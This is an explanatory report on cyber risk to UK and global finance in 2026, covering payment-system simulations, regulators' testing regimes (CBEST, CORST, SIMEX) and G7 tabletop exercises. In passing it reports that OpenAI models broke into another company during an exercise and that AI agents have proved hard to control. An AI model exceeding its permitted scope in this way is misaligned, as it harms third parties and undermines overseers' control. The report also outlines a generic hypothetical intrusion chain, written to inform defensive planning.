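Eisenbach, Kovner and Lee (2020), economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, ran much the same experiment in *Cyber Risk and the U.S. Financial System*, using real payment records from Fedwire, the US central bank's system for large payments. They assumed that one of the five most active banks could receive payments but not send any for a full day, and calculated the reserves the other banks would have at the end of it. They counted a bank as impaired if its reserves fell far enough below its own recent average.

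On average, 6% of institutions became impaired, meaning they were unusually short of reserves, not that they failed. Excluding the bank under attack, these institutions held about 38% of bank assets. Their share of assets was so much larger because large banks send much of their money to other large banks. Many of the impaired banks could have borrowed to cover the shortage.

The economists then changed the assumptions. An attacker who knew the worst date to hit a particular large bank could cause 38% more impairment than one who did not. When the other banks hoarded liquidity, the average impairment rose by only about 1%, but the payments they held back could exceed 2.5 times daily US GDP. (Financial firms move the same money many times, so this does not mean that the economy would lose two and a half days' output.) The impairment measure, which is based on bank reserves, barely reflected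 these stopped payments, so there is good reason not to judge an attack by reserves alone.

The length of the outage mattered more. The average shortage grew from $122 billion on the first day to $1 trillion by day five, or roughly 20% of the Federal Reserve's balance sheet at the time. If the attacked bank can restore its payments within a day, other banks therefore avoid most of the shortage.

An attack through a shared service provider could do more damage than an attack on a single large bank. When the economists simulated disabling every client of a provider that served several large and medium-sized banks, banks holding an average of 60% of assets became impaired. Small banks could matter too. On 9% of days, the economists could find a group of domestic banks, each with less than $10 billion in assets, whose joint failure to pay would impair at least one of the largest institutions.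 Including foreign banks' US branches of the same size raised this to 72%. Supervisors who protected only the biggest banks would miss such a group, although an attacker would have to work out which banks belonged to it.

The simulation cannot show how people would behave, and its main version assumes that the other banks and the authorities take no action all day. *Cyberattacks and Financial Stability* (Kotidis and Schreft, 2022) studies a real attack that disrupted a technology supplier to US banks for several days. The supplier's clients sent fewer payments over Fedwire, and the banks due to receive them got less money than usual, so the liquidity channel exists outside simulations. But the banks that were short of money used their reserves or borrowed, and the shortage did not spread to more banks. They had plentiful reserves at the time, which banks might not have if an attack came during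 a financial crisis.

### Confidence

Missing payments affect only firms that were expecting money, but a loss of confidence can also reach firms with no connection to the attack, because it depends on what people believe.

Suppose 20 banks use the same program, and reports emerge that an intruder has got into two of them, but the two aren't named. A money market fund lends each of the 20 banks £100 million overnight and, at 4% a year, earns about £11,000 a night on each loan. The fund estimates that late repayment by one bank would cost it £200,000. Each bank has a one-in-ten chance of being affected, so the expected cost is £20,000 a loan. That is more than the interest, so the fund stops lending to all 20, and 18 healthy banks lose that funding. If the fund knew which two were affected, it would keep lending to the rest.

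A bank that has not been breached will find it hard to prove this quickly. Financial firms took more than half a year on average to identify a breach, according to data that Eisenbach and colleagues cite. People may therefore doubt a bank that announces on the first morning that it has found no intruder, even if it is telling the truth.

An ordinary bank run happens because people who withdraw early get their money and those who wait may not. Eisenbach and colleagues point out that a cyberattack can weaken this motive, since a bank whose systems are down cannot pay anyone. But uncertainty about getting their money could also lead people to withdraw from parts of the bank that still work, or from other banks while they still can. Deposit insurance would reassure some of them, but it protects savers against a bank's failure and does not help someone who cannot buy food that evening because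 the bank's systems are down.

False records would probably damage confidence more than an outage. Customers of an offline bank expect their balances to be unchanged when it comes back. If an intruder has altered balances, the bank may have to argue with customers and other firms about who owns what. Eisenbach and colleagues warn that this legal uncertainty could greatly lengthen the recovery. A prompt announcement works for an outage but could be a mistake when records may be false, because a bank that declared its records sound and then had to withdraw the claim would find it hard to regain trust.

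### What officials concluded in 2026

In his August letter to the G20's finance ministers and central bank governors, Bailey wrote that frontier AI might materially change the speed, scale and economics of cyber risk and undermine confidence across markets, "especially due to highly concentrated third-party service providers", as quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Financial Stability Board Sounds the Alarm Over Frontier AI Risks*. He asked firms and technology companies to prepare for "simultaneous disruption across multiple firms or shared technology dependencies" (Martin, 2026, *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses 'most immediate concern'*). He also stressed strong response and recovery for financial firms and asked governments to support the safe release of AI models, according to the Financial Stability Board's (2026) summary. His advice to prepare holds even if such an event is unlikely,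 provided it would be very damaging.

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) had reached a similar view in May. Its staff argued that AI reduces the time and cost of finding weaknesses, which makes attackers more likely to hit widely used systems at the same time. They described cyber risk as increasingly about "correlated failures", according to Editorji's *IMF warns AI-driven cyber threats could destabilize global financial markets*. They also wrote that extreme losses could "trigger funding strains, raise solvency concerns, and disrupt broader markets", as quoted in Dawn's *IMF warns of ‘inevitable’ AI cyber threats* (2026). Eisenbach and colleagues tried to estimate how far such a liquidity problem could threaten solvency in the US. If disputed payments or interrupted trades turned the missing payments into permanent losses, a badly affected bank, at the 95th percentile, could lose an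 amount equal to 37% of its main loss-absorbing capital. Most affected banks would lose much less.

In its *Financial Stability Report* published on 26 November, the Bank of England judged that cyber and operational risks had "risen significantly" and that common and critical dependencies could intensify disruption. It was more concerned than in July because AI agents and freely downloadable models had become more sophisticated, and because recent incidents had shown how hard AI agents are to control, both individually and in groups. It also thought these developments were tying financial firms more closely together through common technologies and providers.

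The Bank has good evidence, including the AI Security Institute's tests, that attacks are becoming easier. Its view that firms are becoming more closely connected fits the survey's findings about outside AI suppliers. But the Bank is still relying on judgement about how much damage an attack on a common supplier would cause, which its 2027 stress test may help to check.

The report also says that government bond yields are near two-decade highs in several advanced economies, hedge funds have borrowed heavily, and investors are financing AI companies in increasingly complex and circular ways. A serious failure at a large AI or cloud company could therefore interrupt banks' services and reduce the value of their investments on the same day. Eisenbach and colleagues found that banks with less stable funding were more likely to become impaired, so an attack in a bad month for markets would probably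 spread further than the same attack in a calm one. An attacker who wanted to cause the most disruption could wait for a bad month.

### ION, ICBC and CrowdStrike

Three disruptions show how the channels work in practice, and all three stopped short of a crisis.

On 31 January 2023 the ransomware gang LockBit attacked a division of ION, which makes software that brokers use to process trades in futures and other derivatives. ION disconnected the affected servers, and 42 clients lost the service. Some brokers went back to matching trades by hand and on spreadsheets. They could not report their positions on time, so the US derivatives regulator postponed its weekly report on traders' positions.

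Several firms relied on ION, but its failure caused mostly administrative problems. The exchanges and clearing houses, which stand between buyers and sellers, kept running. The US Treasury said the problem affected a small number of small and medium-sized firms and posed no systemic risk. These firms also had few enough trades for staff to process by hand, at least for some days, whereas a large bank has too many retail payments for that.

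In November 2023, LockBit also attacked the New York brokerage of the Industrial and Commercial Bank of China (ICBC), the world's largest bank by assets. The brokerage settled trades in US government bonds for its clients. It disconnected its systems, and a messenger reportedly carried settlement details across Manhattan on a USB stick. Because the brokerage could not settle trades normally, it temporarily owed about $9 billion, far more than its capital, to BNY Mellon, the bank that handled its settlements.

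The attack spread through the liquidity channel, leaving BNY Mellon waiting for $9 billion. The damage stayed limited largely because the brokerage's Chinese parent bank supplied the money. The parent's systems were separate, so the intruder had not disabled them too. The brokerage's clients could also send trades elsewhere. A broker of the same size without a rich parent might have failed within days, and BNY Mellon might have had to pursue the money through a bankruptcy court.

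On 19 July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike accidentally crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, including machines at banks and stockbrokers. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but staff often had to repair crashed machines one at a time. Some bank customers could not log in and some traders could not work, though the main payment systems and exchanges stayed open.

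The CrowdStrike failure reached far more firms than the attack on ION, but it was milder in other ways. CrowdStrike identified the cause and told customers how to respond within hours. The update damaged no records, so banks had no reason to distrust one another's payments. An attacker sending destructive code by the same route would not have explained the cause or the fix, and could have wiped the machines in the 78 minutes that the faulty update was available.

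### Is the past a good guide?

No cyberattack has yet caused a systemic financial crisis, although criminals and hostile states have had decades to cause one. In 2017 the NotPetya malware spread from an update to a Ukrainian accounting program, struck banks and companies across the country, and did billions of dollars of damage worldwide, but no run on the world's banks followed. Central banks can lend, firms can do urgent work by hand, and most attackers want the financial system to keep working so that they can steal from it.

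Officials reply that past evidence covers attacks on one firm or one supplier at a time, and that AI makes simultaneous attacks cheaper. Until recently, anyone who wanted to hit 20 banks at once needed either a flaw they all shared or 20 skilled teams. Now an attacker can run 20 copies of an AI model, each looking for weaknesses in a different bank. At the Zero Energy test's median cost of $168, attacking 20 such networks would cost about $3,360. Using different systems therefore protects banks less than it used to.

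But those networks had no security staff, and attacking many banks at once gives defenders more chances to notice. If 20 banks each have a 10% chance of noticing an intruder on a given day, the chance that none of them does is only about 12%. A bank that notices can warn the others. A slow attack on many banks is therefore harder to hide than an attack on one, provided that the banks share warnings immediately and know what to look for. The defenders' advantage largely disappears if the whole attack takes five hours, or if each intruder uses a different flaw and leaves different traces.

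The record is stronger evidence about motives than about ability, because cheaper tools may make criminals more capable but do not give them a reason to bring down the banking system. But a hostile state at war might already have one, and a careless criminal's malware could spread further than intended. The three disruptions also ended well partly because of conditions that would not hold in a wider attack. ICBC could rescue one brokerage but could not have rescued ten unrelated ones, and brokers can switch to a competitor only if the competitor is still working. Officials are right to plan for several failures at once, although nobody has enough evidence to say how likely that is.

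### The UK regime for critical third parties

Until recently, most companies that supply technology to banks did not answer to the banks' regulators. In 2023, Parliament gave the Bank, the PRA and the FCA powers over *critical third parties*, which are suppliers whose failure could threaten the stability of the UK financial system or confidence in it. The regulators' rules took effect on 1 January 2025, but they apply to a company only after the Treasury designates it.

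A designation usually begins with a recommendation from the regulators. According to Linklaters, the Treasury then writes to the company, which has three months to respond, and the Treasury decides within three months after that. This process is careful but slow for a market in which a new AI model can become important in weeks. If the regulators had recommended a company in May 2026, a month after Mythos appeared, the final decision might not have come until November.

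The Treasury's first designations of critical third parties took effect on 13 July 2026 and covered the four largest cloud providers to UK finance: Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle. On 17 November the Treasury added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 (Wraight, 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*). Form3 processes payments and runs its service on several cloud providers at once, which should keep payments moving if one fails.

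Designated companies must follow six fundamental rules similar to the broad principles that bind financial firms, according to Pinsent Masons' *Cloud provider designations ‘bring UK critical third parties regime to life’*. They must identify and manage risks to their critical services, and keep regulators and client firms informed during major incidents. This information can help preserve confidence, because lenders who learn quickly which firms are affected have less reason to avoid the others. The regulators can collect information and assess a supplier's resilience, but they oversee only the services that matter to the financial system. Banks remain responsible for choosing their suppliers and planning for what happens if a supplier fails, according to the FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026).

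The EU began with 19 designated technology suppliers in November 2025 (HSF Kramer, 2026), while the UK had only nine a year later. The Treasury wants to keep the list short and concentrate on suppliers that could endanger the whole system, which is reasonable if the regulators' staff can examine only a few companies properly. But ION, CrowdStrike, Anthropic and OpenAI are not on the UK list. Dame Meg Hillier of the Treasury Committee said in July that a time might come to designate specific AI companies.

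An AI company is a strong candidate for designation as a critical third party if many banks could not approve payments or detect fraud without its model, but a weaker one if staff use the model mainly to draft emails, however many banks subscribe. The Treasury therefore needs to know what firms use a supplier for, as well as how many use it. From 18 March 2027, new rules will require firms to report operational incidents and their arrangements with third parties, which should give regulators more of this information. They could learn, for instance, that 40 banks depend on a small software company they had not considered recommending for designation.

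Regulators are consulting until 19 January 2027 on how to recover the cost of overseeing the designated companies, according to Financial News' *Regulators seek views on how to recover cost of overseeing cloud providers* (2026). If those companies pay, they may charge banks more. That would be fair, because banks and their customers benefit when a shared supplier becomes less likely to fail.

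## How UK authorities test banks' defences and recovery

UK regulators get much of their information about a bank's readiness from the bank's own self-assessments and incident reports. They can check this information in three ways. In CBEST, hired testers try to break into one firm's live systems. In SIMEX, many firms and the authorities act out a crisis together. In the Bank of England's cyber stress tests, firms work out how a given scenario would affect them, their customers and the financial system.

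| | CBEST | SIMEX | Cyber stress test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | One important firm at a time, by requirement | Financial firms, their trade body and the authorities | Systemic firms that accept an invitation, in rotation |
| What goes in | Research on likely attackers, then a controlled attack | An invented crisis | A set scenario, plus the firms' own data |
| What comes out | A list of that firm's weaknesses | Lessons about working together | Estimates of how the disruption would spread |
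| If a firm does badly | It plans repairs, and its supervisors follow them up | It gets no grade | It cannot fail, but supervisors may question it |

The regulators publish general findings and do not name the firms that did badly.

### CBEST: attacking a live bank

Regulators require firms they consider important to the whole financial system to undergo CBEST testing, according to American Banker's *UK cyber tests show banks' struggle with cybersecurity basics*. Specialists work out which attackers might plausibly target the firm's important business services, and how. Accredited testers then imitate those attackers on the firm's live systems. Only a few managers know in advance, so the security staff respond as they would to a real intruder.

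The Bank of England's *2025 CBEST Thematic* contains the latest published results, from 13 assessments in 2025. The firms included banks, insurers, asset managers and companies that run market infrastructure. The testers most often played state-backed hackers, organised criminals or malicious insiders. In total, 469 of their tactics succeeded, or about 36 per firm. A tactic is one step of an attack, such as stealing a password or hiding from monitoring software, so the firms did not suffer 469 breaches. The review does not report how many tactics failed or how often security staff caught the testers, so outsiders cannot tell whether 36 is a good or bad result.

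Most of the weaknesses were ordinary. In a hypothetical attack that combines them, a tester finds the names of a bank's payments staff on social media, phones the helpdesk pretending to be one of them, and asks for a new password. The helpdesk provides one without checking who is calling. The tester then opens a shared folder and finds a spreadsheet of other people's passwords, including an administrator's. The bank has not separated its software development systems from those that serve customers, so the tester moves from one to the other. The bank's monitoring is badly tuned and raises no alarm. Across the 2025 assessments, testers exploited all of these weaknesses, as well as unpatched machines.

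This attack could succeed even against a bank that installs every patch on the day of release. Nikhil Rathi of the FCA said in a speech on 1 December that attack tools were getting smarter but "the origins of a breach are often simple" (FCA, *The Danger Of Waiting For Certainty*, 2026). The NCSC similarly observed that the AI-driven attacks of the autumn used no new weaknesses.

The same basic failings keep recurring. The Bank of England's *2023 CBEST Thematic* "again" stressed the simple practices that prevent many common incidents, almost ten years after the programme began. This suggests that firms learn much less from reading about other firms' weaknesses than from having testers exploit their own. It does not prove that any particular bank ignored its results, because the regulators do not test the same firms every year.

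The 2025 review also shows a small limitation of self-assessment. Firms rated their own handling of *threat intelligence*, meaning information about who might attack them and how, and on average they beat their targets in all four areas. Threat intelligence is only one part of defence, so a firm can score well and still be broken into. A board that saw only the scores would have had little idea of what the testers could do.

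After a test, the firm draws up a plan to fix the flaws the testers found. The review advises firms to check that each fix has reduced the risk, and to respond to the testers' broader recommendations as well as the individual flaws. Resetting one exposed password, for example, doesn't stop staff from keeping passwords in spreadsheets. Because different testers try different methods, regulators also want firms to change testers between assessments, and will question firms that don't. In 2024 the regulators introduced a similar scheme, STAR-FS, which they encourage firms outside CBEST to use.

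CBEST has two limits that matter for Breeden's warning. It shows much more about defence than about recovery, because testers can demonstrate that they could have encrypted the payment system but cannot safely encrypt it while customers are using it. The latest published tests also took place before Anthropic announced Mythos. The review lists AI-driven automation among the techniques of highly capable attackers, which does not mean the testers used it. Business Quarter reported that the Bank is now updating CBEST to reflect what attackers can do.

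### SIMEX: rehearsing a crisis together

CMORG, the group through which the industry and the authorities prepare for disruption, develops and runs the SIMEX exercises. The 2024 exercise simulated a major infrastructure failure that forced the whole financial sector to shut down and restart, according to FF News' *SIMEX 24*. The sector can only practise this in a simulation because nobody could try it on live systems.

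A rehearsal can reveal conflicts between sensible plans. One bank might plan to send its urgent payments through a second bank, while the second plans to disconnect from any bank under attack. Each could test its own plan for years without noticing the conflict. But a rehearsal relies on what people say they would do. If a manager says the standby system is running, the exercise continues without checking that it is.

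On 20 October 2026, the same month that CMORG rehearsed the failure of a global cloud provider, an outage at Google Cloud disrupted online services at several UK banks. It began shortly after seven in the morning in London, according to the Associated Press' *Google Cloud outage hits UK banks* (2026). A power failure caused the outage, and the affected brands included Lloyds, Halifax, HSBC and Revolut, according to YAC News' *FCA chief says Britain is unready for cyber and hybrid attacks* (2026). The outage tested those banks' backups better than any discussion could, because it showed whether the backups started when needed. It was a poor test of how banks would respond to a cyberattack, because a power cut leaves no intruder in their systems and gives them no reason to distrust one another's.

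The FCA and the Ministry of Defence have also run a rehearsal, the Defence, Security and Resilience Lab, with about 120 leaders from finance, government and defence. The scenario combined false satellite navigation signals across a region, damage to several undersea cables, and a cyberattack on a station where cables come ashore. Rathi said that many of the plans firms had designed alone failed once the simulated attack began. He gave no number, and the exercise's rules barred attributing remarks to anyone, so outsiders cannot tell which plans failed or why. His account is still plausible, because firms that plan separately have little chance to discover that they rely on the same cable.

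Firms in the exercise also told the FCA that they wanted more certainty about the threats before spending more on their defences. Rathi called this an instinct to delay. His criticism is persuasive for defences that take years to build, but weaker for those that a firm can buy quickly once the threat is clear.

### The Bank's cyber stress tests

The Bank uses its cyber stress tests to examine what happens when a service stops working or its records become unreliable. Firms supply data, attend workshops and explain how they would respond, without touching live systems. These tests are separate from the Bank's best-known stress tests, which measure whether banks have enough capital to survive a recession.

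In the 2022 test scenario, an attacker working with an insider altered payees' details at two firms at the same time, so that retail payments would go to the wrong accounts, according to Financial Institutions News (2023). A firm that kept paying on time might send its customers' money to a thief, but stopping to check every payee would make it miss its deadlines. The Bank of England wanted to know how quickly firms could work out what kind of disruption they faced, and how missing the FPC's impact tolerance for payments would affect financial stability.

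One lesson from the Bank of England's *Cyber and Operational Resilience Stress Test (CORST)* was that firms should plan to reduce the harm from a late payment as well as look for another way to send it. If wages are stuck, for instance, a bank can let the employees overdraw until the money arrives. This doesn't require a working payment system, only a decision to lend and a reliable record of who the customers are. The FPC also revised its own impact tolerance because of the test, which may be the clearest sign that the exercise was worthwhile.

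In 2024 the Bank's cyber stress test moved to wholesale services and the settlement of transactions. The scenario had three versions: a suspected attack, a confirmed one and a longer one. According to Financial Institutions News' *BoE sets out thematic findings from 2024 Cyber Stress Test*, participants modelled scenarios well and had mature response plans, but they did not fully understand the FPC's tolerance or how disruption at their own firm could lead to wider instability. This gap is understandable because managers answer for their own bank, and disconnecting from everyone at the first suspicion of an attack may be safest for that bank but harmful to others.

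The test also raised the possibility that a firm with limited capacity might put one large payment that matters to the financial system ahead of thousands of small ones, and then face complaints that it had treated the small customers unfairly. The FCA confirmed how its principle of treating customers fairly applies to such choices. Settling this in advance was useful because a bank is unlikely to get careful legal advice during an incident.

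These tests were voluntary and exploratory. The Bank said explicitly that the 2022 test was not pass-fail, though it expected participants to share their findings with supervisors. This design makes sense because a firm that fears punishment will choose optimistic assumptions, and the Bank will learn less. The drawback is that a firm with poor plans can decline to take part, although few banks would refuse their supervisor lightly. A participant that discovers it would miss its own impact tolerance still has to deal with the problem, because the operational resilience rules are binding.

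The Bank has since renamed the exercise the Cyber and Operational Resilience Stress Test, or CORST, and widened it beyond payments and settlement. It launched the 2026 test in April, using a scenario in which a cloud provider and other suppliers fail. The scenario is aligned with that of SIMEX 26, so firms can rehearse their decisions in one exercise and estimate the financial consequences in the other. The Bank will publish the findings in summer 2027.

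### The plans for frontier AI

According to Business Quarter's account of the Bank of England's November *Financial Stability Report*, the 2027 CORST will include a scenario involving frontier AI. The test will examine how AI-related disruption could affect financial stability, including how individual firms and the sector would respond and restore services. The account does not specify the attack, the firms taking part, the launch date or the imaginary attacker's abilities.

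How much firms learn about AI will depend on the attack chosen for the scenario. If the scenario begins after an AI model has encrypted one bank's payment system, the bank will face the same recovery as after any ransomware attack, and the AI element will add nothing. A more useful scenario would have to specify how quickly the attack moves, how many firms it hits, and whether the attacker uses the same flaw at each.

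In a separate exercise scheduled for December 2026, the authorities themselves will examine how they would coordinate their responses to simultaneous incidents involving frontier AI. Their aims could easily conflict. If three banks reported intruders within an hour, the Bank might want all three to keep making payments as long as possible, while the NCSC wanted the infected machines taken off the network and the FCA wanted customers told what was happening. Each request is reasonable, but an engineer could not carry out all of them at once. Agreeing in advance who decides would save the banks hours. No findings from the exercise had appeared by 5 December.

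The Bank may also test AI's effects on markets through its *system-wide exploratory scenario*, which examines how banks, investors and asset managers together would react to a shock. The exercise does not test whether a bank can restore its systems from backups. Turmoil caused by AI was one option for the next round, according to Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026), a Bloomberg report based on unnamed sources. One of them said that the Bank had not made a decision. The current round, on private markets, already includes a fall in the value of AI companies.

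### What AI changes in a test

#### Speed

If a bank's staff need eight hours to notice an intruder and cut off the affected machines, they would stop a human tester who needs 20 hours to reach the payment system, but not an AI model that needs five. The bank's figures are invented, but the quickest run on AISI's Zero Energy network took a little over five hours. A bank that did well against human testers in 2025 therefore cannot assume it would do well now.

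CBEST's testers could use AI models, but this is risky on live systems. A model may not detect that it is about to crash the payment system, whereas a human tester could stop and call someone. OpenAI's models have already broken into another company during an exercise. Testers could instead attack a copy of the bank's network. That would protect customers, but a copy lacks the normal traffic in which an intruder hides, and the staff watching it would probably know they were being tested. A sensible compromise might be to let the model search and plan freely in the copy and have people carry out the risky steps on the real systems.

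Speed also affects discussion-only exercises. If managers have a whole morning to discuss an attack that would take five hours at night, they are practising with more time and more colleagues than they would have in a real attack. The organisers could run the exercise in real time and start it without warning.

#### Several firms at once

CBEST tests one firm at a time, so a firm can pass even if its recovery plan would fail when other firms are attacked at the same time. Suppose six banks each plan to send 100,000 urgent payments a day through the same backup provider, which can handle 300,000 a day. Each plan works when tested separately, but if an attack disables all six banks, half of the payments have to wait. Similarly, the specialist companies that banks call after a breach may have enough staff for only two or three large clients at once.

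In the FCA's exercise with the Ministry of Defence, firms understood their own weaknesses better than those they shared with competitors. The FCA therefore asked each firm to check its backup assuming that competitors would turn to the same provider at the same time, YAC News reported. A bank can't easily do this alone because it doesn't know its competitors' plans. Regulators can collect those plans and add up the demand on each provider, which is one of the strongest reasons for them to run tests across the sector.

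#### Scenarios that go out of date

The 2026 stress test will take about 15 months from its launch to the publication of its findings. If the 2027 test keeps to the same timetable, its lessons will appear in summer 2028. At AISI's February estimate of a 4.7-month doubling time, the length of cyber task that the best models can complete would grow about ninefold in 15 months:

**2^(15 ÷ 4.7) ≈ 9.**

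Nobody knows whether the trend will last, and a model that can do tasks nine times as long is not nine times as dangerous. But a scenario that seems far-fetched when officials write it could be out of date by the time other firms read the results. AISI had this problem with Zero Energy, which the models solved much sooner than it expected.

The Bank can reduce the problem by writing the scenario around effects. "Payments fail at four banks within an hour" will remain a useful starting point however good AI models become, because the banks must still restore payments. This approach works well for testing recovery but does little to test defence, because it assumes the attack has already succeeded. CBEST is better for testing defence because each new assessment can use the methods attackers are using that month. The Bank could also settle the outline of a stress test early and decide the attacker's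 speed and skill shortly before firms begin work.

### The dispute over the Bank's own defences

The Bank of England, which tests other institutions, is also a target itself. Banks settle payments with one another through accounts at the Bank, so an intruder in its systems could do more damage than one in almost any commercial bank.

In July 2026, Connor Axiotes warned in the Daily Mail that people had lost control of their "most awesome creation since the atom bomb". Andrew Bailey replied on 23 July in *Letter from the Governor to the Daily Mail* (Bailey, 2026). He agreed with Axiotes about the seriousness of frontier AI but called his assertion that the Bank's cyber defences were unsophisticated "totally wrong, unfounded and dangerous". Bailey said the Bank had the right investment, expertise and capabilities and worked closely with the NCSC, but he would not discuss its defences in detail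 "for obvious security reasons".

The reason is good, because an account detailed enough to convince an expert would also help an intruder. But it leaves the public with one man's assertion against another's. Bailey is far better informed, but he has an obvious interest in reassuring people. His letter is therefore evidence that the Bank takes the question seriously, but only weak evidence that its defences would hold.

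His claim about the banks was less well supported. He wrote that the Bank requires them to "prove to us" through stress tests and penetration testing that they can detect attacks, patch faster and recover. CBEST is compulsory for the most important firms, but it mainly tests defence. The cyber stress tests examine recovery, but they are voluntary, have no pass mark and rely on firms' own accounts of what they would do. A bank can take part in both without proving that it can rebuild its payment system.

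Outsiders cannot check the banks' results either. The Bank of England's *2022 CBEST thematic findings* notes that when the regulators wrote to senior managers about the 2022 assessments, they put the details in an unpublished appendix. Later reviews describe common weaknesses more fully but still do not name the firms that had them. Secrecy about individual firms is justified, because naming a bank with poor defences would invite attacks on it and might frighten its customers into leaving.

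Secrecy is harder to justify for averages across firms. The regulators could publish the share of CBEST assessments in which security staff noticed the testers, how long the staff took to notice them, and how many of the previous year's findings firms had fixed on time. The Bank's own systems can't be averaged in this way, but an independent reviewer with security clearance could inspect their defences in private and report a general verdict to the Treasury Committee. Neither measure would help an attacker much, and Parliament would no longer have to rely entirely on the Bank's word.

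## The G7 exercise: what was agreed and how earlier ones worked

UK authorities can test only the firms they regulate, but a flaw in widely used software endangers banks in every country where it runs. If intruders used such a flaw against banks in London, Toronto and Tokyo on the same day, authorities in all three countries would have to decide whom to warn, what to switch off and what to tell the public. None could order the others to act. The G7's finance ministers and central bank governors want to rehearse such decisions.

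### The decision in Bangkok

The ministers and governors met in Bangkok on 15 October 2026, the same day that Breeden said banks could no longer assume their defences would withstand AI-driven attacks. Describing the result at a press conference on 16 October, Japan's finance minister, Satsuki Katayama, said that tabletop exercises would now take place "at the G7 and elsewhere", and called this a big advance. In a *tabletop exercise*, officials or managers talk through their decisions in an invented crisis without touching live systems. *片山財務相、バンコクのG20に「ほぼ全員が本人出席、意味あった」 第2次補正は「予断持てず」* (春夏冬, 2026) reports her remarks, quoting the Japanese finance ministry's record.

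Colliander (2026), in *AI-attacker mot banker ökar*, relayed more details that Katayama and one of her officials gave Reuters. The G7's deputy finance ministers discussed the idea before the ministers approved it. The exercises will simulate AI-driven attacks and test how financial authorities respond. The official said the authorities would use the results to check their procedures and revise their crisis manuals. Private financial firms may take part, depending on the scenario.

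Officials had not announced a date for the exercises by 17 October, according to EconoTimes' *G7 Plans Tabletop Exercises on Artificial Intelligence Risks* (2026). InternetUA's *Країни G7 проведуть спільні навчання для захисту фінансової системи від кібератак* (2026) reported that finance ministries and central banks would take part, but that the G7 had not settled the final list of participants or published the scenarios or the length of the exercises.

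France, which held the G7 presidency, was more reserved than Katayama. In a communiqué, it said the ministers and governors had discussed how frontier models affect cyber risk in finance and how to strengthen "collective preparedness". According to Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *G7*, this only partly confirmed an earlier Financial Times report about tabletop exercises. The evidence for the agreement is therefore mainly Katayama's account. She was at the meeting, so she is a good source, but her account doesn't commit the other members to a deadline.

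Press accounts also disagree about what the exercises would test. The Japanese official said they would test the authorities. Коммерсантъ's *Страны G7 проведут ИИ-стресс-тесты для банков* (2026), relaying the Financial Times, described simulated AI attacks on the largest banks and likened them to the bank capital stress tests introduced after the 2008 crisis. Radiocor wrote of exercises to assess how dangerous frontier AI agents are, which is closer to the work of the AI Security Institute. The official's description is the most reliable, because it comes from a ministry that took part in the decision. The comparison with capital tests is misleading, because a bank that did badly in one might have to raise more money, while a discussion exercise has no such consequence.

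The G7 took five months to agree on an exercise. At a meeting in Paris on 18 May, the finance ministers and central bank governors agreed to exchange information and prepare concrete steps against attacks that use the most advanced models, according to Nation Thailand. Katayama urged them to reach a decision by the leaders' summit in June. The leaders discussed AI there, including a "trusted partners" scheme for access to the strongest models, according to techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*. In July Katayama said that banks could not fix every flaw and that the G7 would discuss criteria for which to fix first, according to Adnkronos' *Japan’s Katayama Says G7 to Discuss AI Defense Standards* (2026). An exercise is probably easier to agree on than common criteria, because no country has to change its rules to hold one.

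On 20 October the G7's digital and technology ministers held a separate online meeting on AI security. *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that the chair's statement left open the option of creating a specialised high-level group. If the G7 creates such a group, financial authorities will have one more body to keep informed during an attack.

### How a tabletop exercise works

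A small planning team starts months ahead by choosing what to test, such as whether supervisors in two countries can agree within an hour to disconnect a supplier. The team writes a scenario that forces this decision and keeps the scenario secret from the *players*, the officials who will take part.

On the day, the team sends the players pieces of news, called *injects*, at set times. An inject might be a phone call from a bank's chief executive, a newspaper headline, or a technical report that turns out to be wrong. The players say what they would do and contact one another as they would in a real crisis. Observers write down each decision, who made it and how long it took. If the players solve a problem too easily, the team can make it harder by announcing, for example, that the one official who knows the supplier is on a plane.

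The team can test communication by giving each country only part of the picture. The authority in Tokyo might learn which program the intruder used, while the one in London learns that the intruder logged in with an extremely long user name. Neither fact alone is enough for other banks to know what to block. If the two authorities don't talk, observers can see which fact wasn't shared, something that is very hard to reconstruct after a real attack.

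The number of participants makes communication difficult. If 23 authorities all tried to call one another, they would need 253 calls:

**23 × 22 ÷ 2 = 253.**

If the seven countries and the EU each name one contact instead, the eight contacts need 28 calls among themselves and 15 more to inform the remaining authorities, or 43 in all. This is much faster, but if one contact is asleep or misunderstands the message, a whole country may miss the message or get it wrong. A rehearsal can show whether the contacts answer and pass the message on correctly.

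Afterwards the players go through the observers' notes together. A useful review ends with a list of changes, each with a person responsible and a deadline, and the next exercise tests whether the changes worked. Without that list, the players may get to know one another better but leave the faults in their manual uncorrected.

### A flaw that hits banks in three countries

In this invented scenario, banks in Japan, the UK and Canada send payment files through the same program, made by a company in Toronto. It is winter, so 7 a.m. in London is 4 p.m. in Tokyo and 2 a.m. in Toronto.

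| London time | News the players receive | Decision tested |
|---|---|---|
| 07:00 | A Tokyo bank's payment files are failing, and nobody knows why | Should Japan warn other countries before it knows the cause? |
| 08:00 | A London bank reports the same failure | Who leads the joint response, and who wakes the supplier? |
| 09:30 | The supplier confirms that attackers are using a flaw for which it has no patch | Should healthy banks switch the program off? |
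| 11:00 | A news site falsely reports that several banks have lost customers' money | Who corrects it, and should anyone name the affected banks? |
| 14:00 | A Toronto bank cannot send a London bank the 2 billion Canadian dollars it owes | Which central bank lends the London bank the money? |
| 10:00 next day | The Tokyo bank has installed a patch, but other banks refuse to reconnect to it | What proof of safety will all three countries accept? |

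At 7 a.m., Japan's supervisors must decide whether to warn other countries before they know what caused the payment failure. Most payment failures have ordinary causes, and others will soon ignore a supervisor who raises a false alarm every month. But if Japan's supervisors wait for proof, the UK authorities lose the hour in which they could have protected their own banks. A sensible compromise is to agree beforehand on a low-key warning that means only "we have a problem and do not yet know why".

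The 9:30 decision is harder because switching off the program would disrupt some countries more than others. In Tokyo it is 6:30 p.m., so most of the day's business is over. London would lose most of a working day's payments. Toronto's banks haven't opened, so Canada could wait, but an intruder may already be inside their systems. If Japan and Canada switch the program off and the UK doesn't, all three could be acting sensibly for their own banks, but London's banks will keep sending files that nobody abroad will accept.

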